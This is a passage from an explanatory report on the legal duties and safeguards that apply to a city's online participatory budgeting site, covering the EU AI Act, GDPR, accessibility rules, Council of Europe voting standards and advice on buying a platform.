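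Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including some forms of social scoring. Organisations must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the European Union has said that they need not guarantee any particular level. According to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026), duties to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI began on 2 August 2026. A chatbot on the budgeting site would have to identify itself as one, unless that is obvious. Providers of older systems that generate text or images had until 2 December to meet the duty to mark their output as artificial.

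The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Residents probably can't rely on this right yet, because the postponement delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk, although it doesn't mention the right itself.

### Other legal duties and standards

Data protection law already covers the whole budgeting site, whether or not it uses AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires *data protection by design*, which means building safeguards for personal data into a system from the start and, by default, using only the data needed for each purpose. The city may need a phone number to send a voting code, but it has no reason to store that number with the resident's ballot. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment when using personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. With some exceptions, it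 gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer.

The EU's 2016 directive on web accessibility requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people, except where full compliance would be a disproportionate burden. Public bodies must also publish a statement on how accessible each site is and give users a way to report problems. These rules should help a blind resident register, but they don't help someone who has no phone or can't read the city's official language.

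The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted standards for electronic voting in 2017. They are recommendations for political elections and referendums, so they don't bind a city running a budgeting vote, though it could choose to follow them. Under these standards, online voting should be only an additional option unless everyone can use it, official voting information should be presented equally, and voters should be able to check that the system recorded their votes correctly. The Council's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024, covers remedies and the protection of democratic processes but binds only states that ratify it.

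### Buying a platform

Most cities buy or download a platform instead of writing one, so they have to secure many of these safeguards when they choose it. Stempeck (2025) wrote a guide for them, published by the United Nations Development Programme with People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy. Stempeck advises buyers to identify their goals, try a platform out and work out its total cost before committing to it. The guide's other recommendations are to check that the platform is accessible, protects personal data and is likely to last, and to consider open-source software.

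The guide's first advice is that city officials commit themselves to inclusion and accountability before they start. It also includes questions to ask suppliers about AI features, and covers user testing, combining online and in-person participation, and evaluating the process afterwards. Stempeck argues that participation has to lead to action.

He drew on earlier research and on interviews with people who develop, run and use platforms. The interviewees probably know what goes wrong, though the developers also have products to promote. This kind of evidence can't show how much a city would gain by following the advice.

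Total cost matters especially for safeguards, because the software's price doesn't cover most of them. Posting codes, staffing voting points, hearing appeals and paying an auditor may cost more than the platform. A town with one part-time official for participation can't do everything in the table. It could begin with three cheap measures: watching a small, varied group of residents try the site, closing submissions before approvals begin, and publishing the council's reasons. It should leave out AI ranking and summaries until it can afford to check what they do.
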